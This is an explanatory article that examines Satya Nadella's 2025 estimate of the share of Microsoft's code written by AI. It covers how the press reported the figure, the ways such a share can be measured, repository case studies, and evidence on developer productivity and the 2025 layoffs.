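# Satya Nadella's April 2025 estimate that AI writes 20–30% of Microsoft's code

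## What Nadella said at LlamaCon and how it was reported

Answering a question on stage in April 2025, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella estimated that AI had written perhaps 20 to 30 percent of the code in the company's repositories. He did not say how Microsoft had arrived at the number or what exactly it counted, and it is unclear from his wording whether he meant all of Microsoft's code or only the code of some projects. News outlets reported the figure the same day, often as a fact about the whole company, and journalists were still using it in 2026.

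Nadella spoke at LlamaCon, Meta's first conference for AI developers, named after Llama, its family of AI language models. He was interviewed by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive. The session page, Meta's *A conversation with Mark Zuckerberg and Satya Nadella* (2025), gives the date as 29 April and lists the topics as trends in AI and how developers can get ahead. The talk closed the conference, and a university archive keeps a copy of the video as Zuckerberg and Nadella's *Welcome to LlamaCon 2025* (2025). It lasted about half an hour and took place at Meta's headquarters in Menlo Park, California, according to GeekWire (2025).

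When Nadella talked about how Microsoft's engineers use AI to write code, he was also talking about a product the company sells. Microsoft owns GitHub, which hosts code repositories for other companies and the public, and through it sells Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. Microsoft has put the number of developers using Copilot at 15 million.

### Some terms

A repository, or repo, holds a software project's files and the history of changes to them. Much of the code in an old company's repositories is old, so it matters whether a percentage describes existing code, meaning everything in a repository at one moment, or new code, meaning whatever people and their tools added during some period.

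Programmers on a shared project usually submit a pull request (PR), a proposed set of changes, instead of editing the main copy directly. Someone reviews the PR before merging it into the repository.

AI code completion tools suggest the next words or lines while a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or ignores them. A coding agent takes a task, writes and runs code for it, and submits the result. Agents were a novelty at Microsoft when Nadella spoke. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI-first product building is unforgiving’, says Satya Nadella* that by November 2026 he was saying that the code editor, the program in which people type their code, had faded within six months of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic.

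The acceptance rate is the fraction of a tool's suggestions that programmers accept. It is easy to confuse with the share of code that AI wrote, but the two can differ widely. Suppose a tool offers 100 one-line suggestions in a day and the programmer accepts 30, an acceptance rate of 30%. If the programmer also typed 270 lines by hand, AI wrote 30 of 300 lines, or 10% of the day's new code. If the programmer typed only 30 lines by hand, AI wrote half of the new code, even though the acceptance rate was still 30%.

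### The exchange

A Dailymotion clip of about a minute has captions for Zuckerberg's question and Nadella's full answer. Zuckerberg asked what percent of the code "being written inside Microsoft at this point" came from AI rather than engineers. His question was about new code across the whole company.

Nadella began by saying that Microsoft tracked two things. The first was "the accept rates itself", which he put at "whatever, 30, 40" and said was "going up monotonically", meaning without dips. He did not explicitly name the second. Instead, he turned to programming languages, since the acceptance rate depends on them. A lot of Microsoft's code is in C++ and C#, and he said the tools had been "pretty good" at C# and "not that great" at C++, though Microsoft had "now gotten better at that". He called Python "fantastic" and said completions had improved as the tools' support for languages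 grew.

He then described code written by agents as "sort of nascent". For greenfield projects, which start from scratch, he said "it's very, very high". He could have meant the share of code, the use of agents or, again, the acceptance rate. He immediately qualified this by saying that "nothing is greenfield in many cases". Programmers at a company like Microsoft spend much of their time on existing software.

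Nadella then began, "I would say maybe at this point, the PR," but broke off to mention that use of Microsoft's code-review agents had increased. When he returned to his estimate, he no longer mentioned pull requests. He may have been thinking of a share of pull requests, and that may have been the other thing Microsoft tracked, but nothing later in his answer confirms either guess.

Nadella's estimate was "maybe 20, 30% of the code that is inside of our repos today". He then added a short phrase about "some of our projects" and finished by saying that these "are probably all written by software". By "software" he meant AI, given what Zuckerberg had asked. Zuckerberg had asked about code that people and AI were writing at the time, but Nadella replied about code already in the repositories. Taken literally, his answer is a larger claim than the same estimate for new code, because Microsoft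 wrote much of its code before AI tools of this kind existed.

Nadella then returned the question, asking "What about you guys?", according to the captions of a Reuters clip, The Manila Times' *Meta & Microsoft CEOs discuss AI overtaking software creation* (2025). Zuckerberg had no comparable number for Meta, GeekWire reported, but predicted that AI might do half of Llama's development within a year. He found it hard to say whether AI had merely completed a given piece of code or written it on its own, according to Techzine's *AI writes 30-40% of Microsoft code*.

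### Where "30–40%" came from

The figure in Techzine's headline is the acceptance rate. In the captions, "30, 40" comes directly after "accept rates itself", about 45 seconds before Nadella mentions any share of the code. Techzine's opening paragraph says 30 percent, so the article gives two different numbers for what looks like the same quantity.

Some reports made a similar mistake about what was rising. In the captioned answer, Nadella said that the acceptance rate was going up, and he also mentioned growth in language support and in the use of review agents. He gave only one estimate for the share of code, for "today", and no earlier one to compare it with. Techzine, however, wrote that he had emphasised that the AI share was increasing. ITPro's *‘Developers will need to adapt’* reported him as adding that the volume of AI-written code was gradually going up, and *Microsoft CEO Nadella*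 (Crouse, 2025) reported him as saying that AI was helping to write increasing amounts of Microsoft's code.

Nadella may well have said elsewhere in the half hour that the share would grow, but a rising acceptance rate is poor evidence that it is growing. A tool that makes only suggestions that are very likely to be right will have a high acceptance rate, yet it may contribute less code than a tool that makes suggestions constantly.

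### "In some of our projects" or "and some of our projects"

The sentence with the estimate has been quoted in two versions that differ by one word. Both captioned clips have "in some of our projects". PC Gamer's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says AI generates 'fantastic' Python code*, which credits the technology news site The Register, also has "in". GeekWire, Crouse, ITPro and TechSpot printed "and some of our projects", as did Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's CEO reveals that AI writes up to 30% of its code*.

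With "in", the phrase limits the claim to some of Microsoft's projects, where AI has written 20–30% of the code. The share in the other projects is left unstated, so the company-wide share could be much lower. As a hypothetical example, if those projects held a fifth of the company's code, and AI wrote a quarter of that code and none of the rest, the company-wide share would be 5%.

With "and", a listener can take the sentence in two ways. "Our repos today and some of our projects" may just list where the code sits. The estimate then covers all the repositories, and mentioning projects adds very little, since a project's code sits in a repository anyway. Tom's Hardware used this reading in the body of its article, which described AI as generating a third of the code in Microsoft's "repositories and projects". Alternatively, "and" may start a second claim, that AI has written some projects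 entirely, in addition to 20–30% of the code in the repositories. The same article's headline used this reading: "some projects may have all of its code written by AI".

The captions support "in", and with it the narrow claim about some projects, but they are not strong evidence. Both sets come from Dailymotion and look machine-made (the Reuters clip's captions spell Llama as "Lama"). "In some" and "and some" sound almost identical in quick speech, so the same transcription software may have made the same guess twice. Counting the outlets that printed each version does not help much either, because reporters often take quotations from one another, as PC Gamer did.

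The grammar slightly favours "and". "Some of our projects are probably all written by software" is ordinary English, whereas in the other reading "are" is the wrong verb for a percentage of code and "all" is puzzling. But Nadella was speaking off the cuff, and several of his other sentences in the same minute are ungrammatical. He may also have said "all" to distinguish code written entirely by AI from code that AI had only helped write.

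Judging by the rest of his answer, Nadella most likely meant that AI wrote 20–30% of the code in some projects only. He had spent most of the answer explaining that results varied with the language and the age of the project, which fits a figure for some projects. He had also called agentic code nascent, and writing a whole project would require agents. If he had meant to announce that AI had written entire Microsoft projects, this would have been the most striking thing he said, yet he went straight on to ask about Meta. His "very, very high" for greenfield work is some evidence that he did mean entire projects. He may also have meant a share across all repositories, which is probably how most readers of the news understood it.

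### How the press changed the claim

Reports dropped the narrow version of the claim first. SiliconANGLE's *Satya Nadella says AI is now writing 30% of Microsoft’s code* (2025), published the evening of the talk, gives the figure as "as much as 30% of all of the code" in the company's repositories. Nadella had used "all" to describe how completely software had written the code, but the article uses it to describe how much code he was talking about.

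Some reports also dropped the bottom of the range. "Up to 30%" and "as much as 30%" are defensible, since 30 was the top of what he said, but they leave out the 20 and the "maybe". The "one-third" in the body of the Tom's Hardware article is higher than anything in his estimate. iAfrica quoted Nadella as saying "Roughly a quarter", which is a fair paraphrase of 20–30%, but the captioned answer contains no such words.

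Some outlets seem to have stretched Nadella's remark about greenfield work into a claim about what kind of code AI was writing. PC Gamer reported him as clarifying that AI was writing fresh code and not overhauling existing code, and Techzine wrote that most of the AI-written code was for new projects. Nadella gave no breakdown of where the AI-written code was, and he had played down how often Microsoft's work is greenfield. New code also isn't always for a new project, since programmers add features to old programs.

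Other reports changed the kind of tool Nadella had described. Computer Weekly's *It's the end of coding as we know it* reports him as saying that an AI agent writes up to 30% of the code in Microsoft's GitHub repositories. In his answer, Nadella mentioned agents mainly to say that their code was at an early stage, and he described code completion in the most detail. Computer Weekly's wording suggests software working through tasks by itself, but some or most of the code may have come from suggestions that an engineer accepted while typing.

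Nadella's remarks on programming languages were also misreported. Techzine wrote that he judged Microsoft's existing C++ code to be of lower quality than its newer Python code, although he was comparing how well AI tools handled the two languages. TechSpot reported him as saying that experienced engineers must review what AI produces and warning that major Windows updates were unlikely to be left to AI alone. Neither statement is in the captioned answer. Both appear in the Tom's Hardware article as the reporter's own comments, which seem to have been misattributed to Nadella later.

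The largest number confused with Nadella's estimate was a 95% forecast by Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Channel 8's *Microsoft CEO* attributes it to Nadella in its headline, which has him saying that AI writes 30% of the company's code and that the share could reach 95% by 2030. The article later explains that Scott had made the forecast earlier. SiliconANGLE had credited it to Scott on the day of the talk and reported that he was talking about all code, not only Microsoft's.

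A January 2026 article about how much code AI was writing at Anthropic and OpenAI reported that Nadella had said AI "was generating about 30% of code" at Microsoft (Fortune, 2026). This version gives one number instead of his two and applies it to the whole company. It also describes code that AI was producing at the time. Zuckerberg had asked about that, but Nadella's reply was about the code already in the repositories.

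## What a share of AI-written code can measure

Whichever way Nadella meant his sentence, the number in it is a fraction:

share of AI-written code = code attributed to AI ÷ all the code counted

Calculating the share of code written by AI requires deciding which code to count, in what unit and at what moment, and when to credit AI. These choices can change the percentage by a factor of two or more, even when the code itself is the same.

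### Which code, and in what unit

Even when only new code is counted, AI's share depends on whether the count includes code that is soon thrown away. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI was writing 90% of the code there, then added that this was true of many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the company-wide share at about 50% of the lines merged into shared code, but probably closer to 90% of all code that was at all useful, including scripts run only once. These were an outsider's estimates, based on public remarks and conversations with staff.

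According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's AI model Claude had written more than 80% of the lines merged into production as of May 2026, while its leaders' figure of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code. Anthropic also noted that some of the remaining lines came from ordinary programs that generate code automatically. Subtracting AI's share from 100% therefore doesn't give the human share.

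The share also depends on the unit counted. Characters suit code completion, since an editor can record each keystroke and each accepted suggestion. Lines suit repositories, which track changes line by line, but a line that a person began and AI finished has to be credited to one of them or split by some rule. Pull requests are the easiest to count but the crudest measure, because a one-word fix counts as much as a new feature. If AI opens three of ten pull requests and adds 20 lines in each, while people add 200 lines in each of the other seven, AI accounts for 30% of the pull requests but about 4% of the added lines.

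### When AI gets the credit

Programmers accept suggestions and then delete or rewrite them after reading them properly. The help page *GitHub Copilot activity breakdown*, from the software metrics company Swarmia, gives the example of an engineer who accepts 200 lines from Copilot on the way to a 10-line pull request. Swarmia tells customers they can't work out the AI share of their code from counts of accepted lines.

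Agents further complicate the counting because they edit files directly and nobody accepts their lines one at a time. GitHub's *Lines of Code metrics* explains that the company therefore counts agent edits as lines added but never as lines suggested. In its sample data, an agent adds 2,342 lines with an acceptance count of zero. An acceptance rate like the "30, 40" that Nadella quoted leaves out such code, so it covers less of what AI writes as programmers move to agents.

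Some of the counting rules are fairly arbitrary. If a programmer copies code out of a chat window, GitHub counts an acceptance when they click the Copy button but not when they press Ctrl+C. Since December 2025, a GitHub dashboard has shown companies how many of Copilot's lines were initiated by users and how many by agents (GitHub, *Track Copilot code generation metrics in a dashboard*, 2025). Neither count includes code that people type themselves, so a company that wants to calculate AI's share has to get the total number of lines from another source.

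One could instead count labels in a project's history. Programmers save their work in commits, and a commit can name a co-author, including an AI tool. In April 2026 Microsoft changed a default in VS Code, its code editor, to the broadest setting for adding Copilot as co-author, It's FOSS reported. The label then appeared on commits made without Copilot, and Microsoft reversed the change in version 1.119, according to TechRadar's *'That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow'*. An AI share calculated from those weeks' labels would have been too high.

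### Google's definition

Google has published a definition clear enough that a reader can check what is in it. In *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024), the formula is:

share = accepted AI characters ÷ (accepted AI characters + characters typed by hand)

The result in June 2024 was 50%, so Google's programmers accepted as many characters from AI as they typed. Chandra and Tabachnyk calculated the programmers' acceptance rate, 37%, by dividing the number of suggestions accepted by the number that had stayed on screen for more than 750 milliseconds while the programmer was not typing.

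Google's 50% is a share of new code, measured in characters at the moment of acceptance. (The later figure of 75%, in TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, is also for new code.) The formula doesn't account for code that the programmer accepts and then deletes. It also leaves out pasted text. *Smart Paste* (Nguyen, Revaj and colleagues, 2025) reports that code at Google is pasted four times more often than it is typed. That ratio may count actions rather than characters, in which case it can't go straight into the formula. If it did hold for characters, then for every 100 characters typed and 100 accepted from AI there would be 400 pasted, and AI's share of everything entering the editor would be 100 out of 600, or about 17%.

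Still, 17% isn't necessarily the right answer. Much pasted code is older work by a person or a tool that a programmer is moving or reusing, so it would be odd to count it as new human work. But some of it may come from a chatbot, and Google's formula would miss that. A company may also not know which text was pasted. The edit logs that Nguyen and colleagues used did not record whether an edit was a paste, a completion or typing, so the researchers had to guess from the size of each insertion.

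### From new code to existing code

Simple multiplication connects the share of new code with the share of existing code. Let f be the fraction of a repository that is recent, in the sense that it dates from after programmers on the project began using AI tools. Let a be the fraction of that recent code that AI wrote. AI wrote none of the older code, so

AI's share of the whole repository = f × a

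If 20% of a repository is recent and AI wrote 30% of the recent code, AI wrote 6% of the whole. The table gives the result for other values.

| Recent part of the repository (f) | AI wrote 30% of it | AI wrote 50% of it | AI wrote 90% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 5% | 9% |
| 20% | 6% | 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 15% | 25% | 45% |
| 100% | 30% | 50% | 90% |

If AI writes half of the new code in a repository, it can have written 25% of the whole repository only if half of all the code is recent. A decades-old project would have to double in size within a few years, or its programmers would have to replace half of it. Even if AI wrote every new line, a quarter of the code would have to be recent. In a project that started last year, all the code is recent, so AI's share of the new code is the same as its share of the whole repository.

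This is why 20–30% of existing code is plausible for some young projects but hard to believe for everything Microsoft has stored since before such tools existed. It is still possible, because a company can start many new repositories, and a few very large ones would raise f company-wide.

The calculation also assumes that a applies to the recent code that remains. If programmers delete AI's lines sooner than their own, a shrinks over time. Suppose AI writes 30% of the lines added in a year, and at the end of the year 50% of AI's lines and 80% of the human lines remain. AI's share of the remaining lines is then 21%.

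The available evidence gives little reason to expect a gap that large, at least for code that has passed review. *Will It Survive?*, a 2026 analysis of 648,959 merged lines in 215 open-source repositories, found that programmers did not modify agents' code sooner than human code. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, then tested how much such findings depend on the method, using 88 combinations of what to track and how to compare it. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. For Devin, an agent that works on its own, the result depended on the statistics used, and comparisons within the same repository showed no difference. Both studies cover only merged code, so they leave out whatever programmers discarded before submitting their work.

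### A worked case: dotnet/runtime

Microsoft develops some of its software in public, which makes it possible to try these measures on a real repository. One such repository, dotnet/runtime, holds the core of .NET, Microsoft's platform for building and running programs. It is old and large, and much of it is in C# and C++, two of the languages Nadella talked about.

In *Ten Months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* (Toub, 2026), Stephen Toub, an engineer on the .NET team, examines the team's pull requests from 19 May 2025, when GitHub's coding agent launched, to 22 March 2026. The agent works in the cloud and opens a pull request only when a maintainer asks for one. Nadella spoke three weeks before the launch, so the data can't be used to check his estimate, but they show how much measures of AI's share can differ for one repository over one period.

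| What is counted | The agent's | All | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests opened | 878 | 6,181 | 14% |
| Pull requests originating at Microsoft | 878 | 3,960 | 22.2% |
| Pull requests merged | 535 | 4,786 | 11% |
| Lines of code | about 95,000 added | 14.16 million in the repository | under 0.7% |

The 22.2% is higher than the 14% only because it excludes pull requests from volunteers outside the company and from bots, such as those that update a project's dependencies. Bots opened another 810 pull requests. Adding these to the agent's, on a literal reading of "written by software", gives 27%.

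The last row is an example of f × a. Ten months of agent work, in a project whose maintainers were keen to try it, came to less than 1% of the existing code. AI's share of the new lines could be many times higher, but calculating it would also require the number of lines that people added in those months.

A few pull requests have a large effect on the line count. Toub started nine pull requests from a phone on a single flight, and one of them added 8,359 lines, almost 9% of the agent's total for the whole period. Another did useful work by cleaning up obsolete settings in 112 files, but it barely affects a count of added lines because it added 316 lines and deleted 2,404.

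Most of the lines added in the agent's merged pull requests (65.7%) were tests, which are not part of the product. Another 29.6%, or roughly 28,000 lines, were production code. In a random sample of 500 merged human pull requests, tests made up a smaller share of the added lines, 49.9%. Maintainers gave the agent a disproportionate amount of test-writing.

That choice of tasks affects every comparison with human work. The maintainers picked jobs they thought the agent could manage, mostly well-defined ones, and kept the harder design work for themselves. Toub therefore warns that the share of pull requests overstates the agent's share of the work.

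Even so, maintainers merged 67.9% of the agent's pull requests that had reached a decision, against 87.1% of those by Microsoft's own staff. Some of the gap came from poor preparation. At first the agent couldn't download the packages it needed to build the code, and its merge rate was 38.1% before the team first changed the setup and 69% afterwards. Other rejected requests were experiments that the team didn't necessarily expect to merge.

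Maintainers reverted the agent's merged code about as often as everyone else's. They reverted 3 of its 535 merged pull requests (0.6%) and 33 of the other 4,251 (0.8%), a difference too small to mean anything. Toub found the reverts by searching titles, so there may have been a few more. The count would also miss any bug that someone fixed later without reverting the pull request.

The table's biggest problem is how it assigns credit. It credits the agent with everything in the pull requests the agent opened, although people had pushed their own commits to 280 of the 535 that were merged. It also credits people with everything in the pull requests they opened, including code that AI wrote on their own machines. Microsoft's figures leave out this local use, which was probably large. Toub's impression from talking to teammates was that most pull requests by then involved significant use of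 AI in design, investigation or coding, which is a much weaker claim than saying AI wrote them.

A ten-month average also hides how quickly use of the agent grew. It opened 24 pull requests in the rest of May 2025 and 196 in February 2026, and 59% of its total came after New Year. *Repo Health Metrics* (2026), a June snapshot of the project's statistics, still describes rapid month-over-month growth. Use also varied between people. The agent opened 77% of the pull requests that Toub was responsible for in this repository between October and March, but only 70 of the 372 people who submitted pull requests had ever used it.

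### A newer repository: microsoft/aspire

The .NET team also maintains microsoft/aspire, a set of tools for building cloud applications that dates from autumn 2023. Over the same ten months, the agent opened 1,130 of the repository's 3,527 pull requests, or 32%, more than twice its share in dotnet/runtime. The share was higher because maintainers asked the agent to do more, and Toub describes the team as an early and aggressive adopter. Maintainers merged 64.8% of the agent's decided pull requests, a slightly lower rate than in dotnet/runtime.

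The age of the code may matter too. Of the seven repositories Toub compares, the agent's share was highest, at 34%, in a software kit the team began in spring 2025, and lowest, at 9%, in the repository for the decades-old C# and Visual Basic compilers. But seven repositories are too few to separate the effect of the code's age from that of its size or its developers' enthusiasm.

Even in aspire, a third of the pull requests can be much less than a third of the code. The agent added about 392,000 lines across all seven repositories, roughly 297,000 of them outside dotnet/runtime. Not all of those went into aspire, but if they had, they would make up 13% of its 2.33 million lines.

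## Why the figure was doubted, and what Microsoft said when asked

The day after Nadella's talk, The Verge pointed out in a short item, *Up to 30 percent of some Microsoft code*, that it was unclear how Microsoft was measuring AI's share or how much code was involved.

### No method, and no definition of "written"

Techzine objected that Nadella had not separated code that AI completed from code that it wrote on its own. It argued that if autocomplete counts as authorship, AI has been writing a huge part of everyone's email for years.

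But programmers don't type the lines that AI completes for them, and Google's published formula openly counts accepted completions. A company can reasonably count them as long as it tells people. Nadella's phrase "written by software" suggests more independence than completions involve, though much of what he had in mind was probably completions.

The programmer Ibrahim Diallo went back to the video and heard far more hedging than the headlines conveyed. In *Is 30% of Microsoft's Code Really AI-Generated?* (2025), Diallo describes using Copilot and a rival tool, Cursor, but reworking each generated function enough to fairly claim authorship. Diallo also asks how Microsoft could track AI's share at all, since code has no obvious marks of its origin, and colleagues can't tell where an AI draft came from once a careful senior developer has revised it. Programmers had the same trouble spotting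 code copied from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site.

Microsoft makes both the editor and the assistant, though, so it can record each suggestion when a programmer accepts it and doesn't have to recognise new AI code by its appearance. To measure the AI share of existing code, which is what Nadella's words describe, it would also have to track each accepted line through every later edit, which makes the objection much harder to answer.

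Others doubted the number because of the age of Microsoft's code. In a forum thread, *Now I understand why at each windows 11 update*, one commenter said they might have believed that AI wrote 20–30% of the code from the past six months, but not 20–30% of repositories that go back years. This is the same reasoning as the f × a calculation, and it is mainly an objection to a company-wide figure.

### The commercial interest

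*Microsoft Factoid* (2025), a blog post responding to Diallo, gives its author's first reaction to the 30% figure as "Nope. Marketing." Diallo had written only that the reports fuelled the hype around tools like Copilot. Microsoft stood to benefit. Windows Central's *Over 15 million developers now use this AI coding tool from Microsoft* opened with Nadella's estimate, then immediately gave Copilot's user count, which had quadrupled in a year.

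A motive to exaggerate is a reason to discount a number, but it doesn't show that the number is false. Nadella's admissions about C++ and agents also made his answer weak as promotion. The commercial interest may have had more effect on which projects he had in mind, since an executive can pick the teams where AI does best and still report their results truthfully.

### What Amanda Silver told The Verge

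In late 2025 Tom Warren, who writes The Verge's Notepad newsletter about Microsoft, asked the company for specifics. His *How Microsoft’s developers are using AI* (2025) draws on unnamed employees and an interview with Amanda Silver, a corporate vice president who leads product for Microsoft's Apps & Agents platform.

Silver would not say how much of Microsoft's code AI was writing. She said AI had become part of code generation, review, testing and deployment, which made it "so hard to pin a precise number" on the lines it contributed. Warren accepted that measuring this was complex. For example, an engineer may submit code while Copilot is running in the editor, or paste in code from elsewhere. But Warren also had the impression that too high or too low a number would hurt Microsoft's marketing, both inside and outside the company.

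She did give other numbers. Microsoft had over 100,000 repositories, some of them more than 20 years old. Its coding agent saved developers an average of 30 minutes on simple tasks, over half a day on medium ones and two weeks on complex ones. The Xbox team had cut the manual effort of moving its core service to a newer version of .NET by 88%. An internal chatbot, ES Chat, saved engineers 46 minutes per task compared with ordinary search, though one source joked that it saved time "in that I don't use it".

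Some of these savings depend on estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI, which is arguably harder to know than whether a person or AI wrote a line. Silver also said that Microsoft counts the pull requests its agents contribute to, so the company could have published their share of all pull requests, as Toub later did for the .NET repositories.

Microsoft told Warren that 91% of its engineering teams used GitHub Copilot. Warren's sources shared data suggesting that AI tool use was much lower in some parts of the company, closer to the 51% of developers who told Stack Overflow they used such tools at work every day. Both could be true, because the first figure is a share of teams and the second is a share of people. If nine out of ten equally large teams used Copilot, but only half the members of each did, 90% of the teams and 45% of the people would be using it.

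Employees also told Warren that executives were unhappy with how often developers used AI and were pushing them to try it first for everything. Such pressure can distort usage figures. In an October 2025 report carried by Michigan Public (2025), which was not specifically about Microsoft, software engineers said they had to keep their superiors happy by making up work they had supposedly done with AI.

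Silver's refusal to give a precise number makes Nadella's estimate somewhat less credible. If AI's lines were too hard to count in late 2025, they can't have been easy to count in April, though they may have been easier, because fewer came from agents and more came from completions, which an editor can log. But Nadella's "maybe 20, 30%" was never precise. Her refusal is easiest to reconcile with his estimate if he was giving a rough impression, perhaps based on data from some teams, and Microsoft had no company-wide count.

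It is also possible that Microsoft had a count and preferred to keep it private. Google had published its share along with a formula, so the difficulties Silver described don't rule out a useful estimate. One Microsoft executive, Judson Althoff, did give a figure of 35%. Microsoft's refusal isn't evidence that the true share was below Nadella's range, because according to Warren the company had reasons to avoid a high number too.

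### Independent estimates from public code

Researchers can't inspect Microsoft's private repositories, but they can estimate how much public code AI has written. The largest such study, *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), estimates that by the end of 2024, four months before LlamaCon, AI was writing 29% of the new Python functions that US developers contributed to open-source projects on GitHub. A function is a self-contained block of code that does one job.

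Daniotti and colleagues trained a classifier to tell human-written functions from AI-written ones. For the human examples, they mostly used code from 2018, before capable AI tools existed. To make the AI examples, they had one language model describe each human-written function in English and another write a new function from the description. The two functions in each pair did nearly the same thing, so the classifier had to learn differences in style.

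They then ran it on 5 million functions from 31 million commits made between 2019 and 2024. The commits came from 100,097 US developers and from samples in five other countries. In tests the classifier scored 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given a random AI-written function and a random human-written one, it would rate the AI-written function as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time.

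Even a good classifier makes mistakes, and these can bias the total. The 2025 preprint by Daniotti and colleagues gives the correction they used:

AI share = (share flagged as AI − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Suppose the classifier catches 90% of AI-written functions and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. If it flags 22% of all functions, the corrected share of AI-written functions is (22 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), or 20%.

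The estimates for the end of 2024 were 23–24% for France and Germany and about 20% for India. The preprint's estimates for Russia and China were 15.4% and 11.7%. In the US, newcomers to GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, and the most experienced users for 27%.

Daniotti and colleagues call their US rate "remarkably similar" to the rates claimed for Microsoft and Amazon, and take this as a sign that their result holds beyond open-source Python. But they measured only new code, and only Python functions in which more than 80% of the lines had changed. Their classifier was also somewhat less accurate on code from real conversations with AI models than on their own test examples.

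The study makes 20–30% believable as a share of new code at a company whose programmers had good access to AI tools, but it doesn't support the same share for all the code Microsoft has stored. Until people outside Microsoft know what Nadella's figure measures, the match between the two figures can't validate either of them.

### From share to productivity

The share of code written by AI can be much larger than the resulting gain in output. Daniotti and colleagues compared the same developers over time and estimated that going from no AI use to a 29% share raised the number of commits by 3.6%. The gain came entirely from experienced developers, whose commits rose by 6.2%. If people went on writing as much code as before, a 29% share would mean about 41% more code in total (1 ÷ 0.71). The researchers think errors in measuring AI use make their estimates too low, and commits are a crude measure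 of output, but the gap between 3.6% and 41% is very large.

A randomised trial gives better evidence about cause and effect. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran one from February to June 2025, the period in which Nadella gave his estimate. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025), 16 developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each task.

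The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The projects were large and mature, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, so they were more like Microsoft's older products than new software. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not hold in other settings or for later models.

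The developers also seem to have produced more code when they used AI. Kwa (2026), a note by a METR researcher, compares completed pull requests from the ten developers who had both tasks that allowed AI and tasks that didn't. Those from AI-allowed tasks added 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines, with a central estimate of 1.83 that Kwa calls sketchy. If a job takes 100 lines by hand and 183 with AI, and the programmer still types 100 of them, AI has written 45% of the code, but the software does nothing extra.

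METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time, tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and 4% less for the new ones (−15% to +9%). In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026), METR called the data unreliable and said it probably understated the speedup. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30–50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse.

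The slowdown no longer describes what AI does for programmers. METR's newest experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), now compares two Anthropic models rather than AI with no AI. Participants used one of the models and had eight hours of active work to make a program for training a model run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on one task, and it measures the gain from a better model, so the gain over working without AI could be larger.

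METR also spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, where Claude was writing more than 80% of merged lines by May. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the speedup. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

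An 80% share would imply five times the output by the simple arithmetic above. Kwa offers one reason why the real gain is smaller, which is that programming is only part of a researcher's job. In the simplest version of Kwa's model,

gain in a researcher's output = M^β

where M is the growth in code and β is the fraction of working time that went on coding before AI. Anthropic's contributors were merging 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding was half the job, the gain is √8, or about 2.8 times. Wordier code or code of little use would lower it, and help with other parts of the job would raise it. Progress in AI also depends on computing power, so the company's overall pace rises by less than its researchers' output.

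Other companies also get less from AI than the growth in code suggests. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but only part of the gains carried through to the firms' software output or employment. With agents, code review became a bottleneck, as reviews took longer and more proposed changes needed revision.

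### Did AI-written code cause the 2025 layoffs?

Two weeks after LlamaCon, Microsoft announced that it would cut about 6,000 jobs. Using state documents, Ford and Day (2025) found in *Microsoft layoffs hit coders hardest with AI costs on the rise* that software engineers held more than 40% of the roughly 2,000 positions cut in Washington, Microsoft's home state. Their article reported this alongside Nadella's estimate, and many readers will have taken the estimate as the explanation for the cuts.

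The evidence for that is the timing and the number of engineers on the list. But the engineers' 40% share of the Washington cuts is disproportionate only if they made up less than 40% of the staff there. Ford and Day make this kind of comparison for managers but not for engineers. Product and technical programme managers made up another 30% of the Washington cuts, and some of the people who lost their jobs had been working on AI.

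Microsoft said it cut jobs to remove layers of management. This isn't very convincing either, since managers made up about 17% of those cut in Washington, roughly their share of the whole company at the end of 2023.

AI may have contributed to the job cuts through the budget. Microsoft was spending heavily on data centres, and its executives had promised to control other costs. A company can cut engineers to pay for AI, or because it expects AI to do their work later, before AI has replaced any of them. If AI had already replaced them, one would expect large productivity gains by spring 2025, but neither METR's first trial nor the commit data shows such gains.

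### Did it cause faults in Windows 11?

The title of the forum thread about Windows 11 updates blames the AI-written code Nadella described for a growing number of bugs. Several people replying reject the premise, and one calls the figure marketing. The two complaints are hard to reconcile, because if Microsoft invented or inflated the figure, it can't explain much about Windows.

One characteristic fault of AI code from that period was trying to use software packages that did not exist. Techzine cited research in which this was true of 5.2% of the packages used by commercial models and 21.7% of those used by open-source models. That makes the suspicion reasonable, but a missing package usually causes an error as soon as someone builds or runs the program, so it is a poor example of a bug that reaches Windows users.

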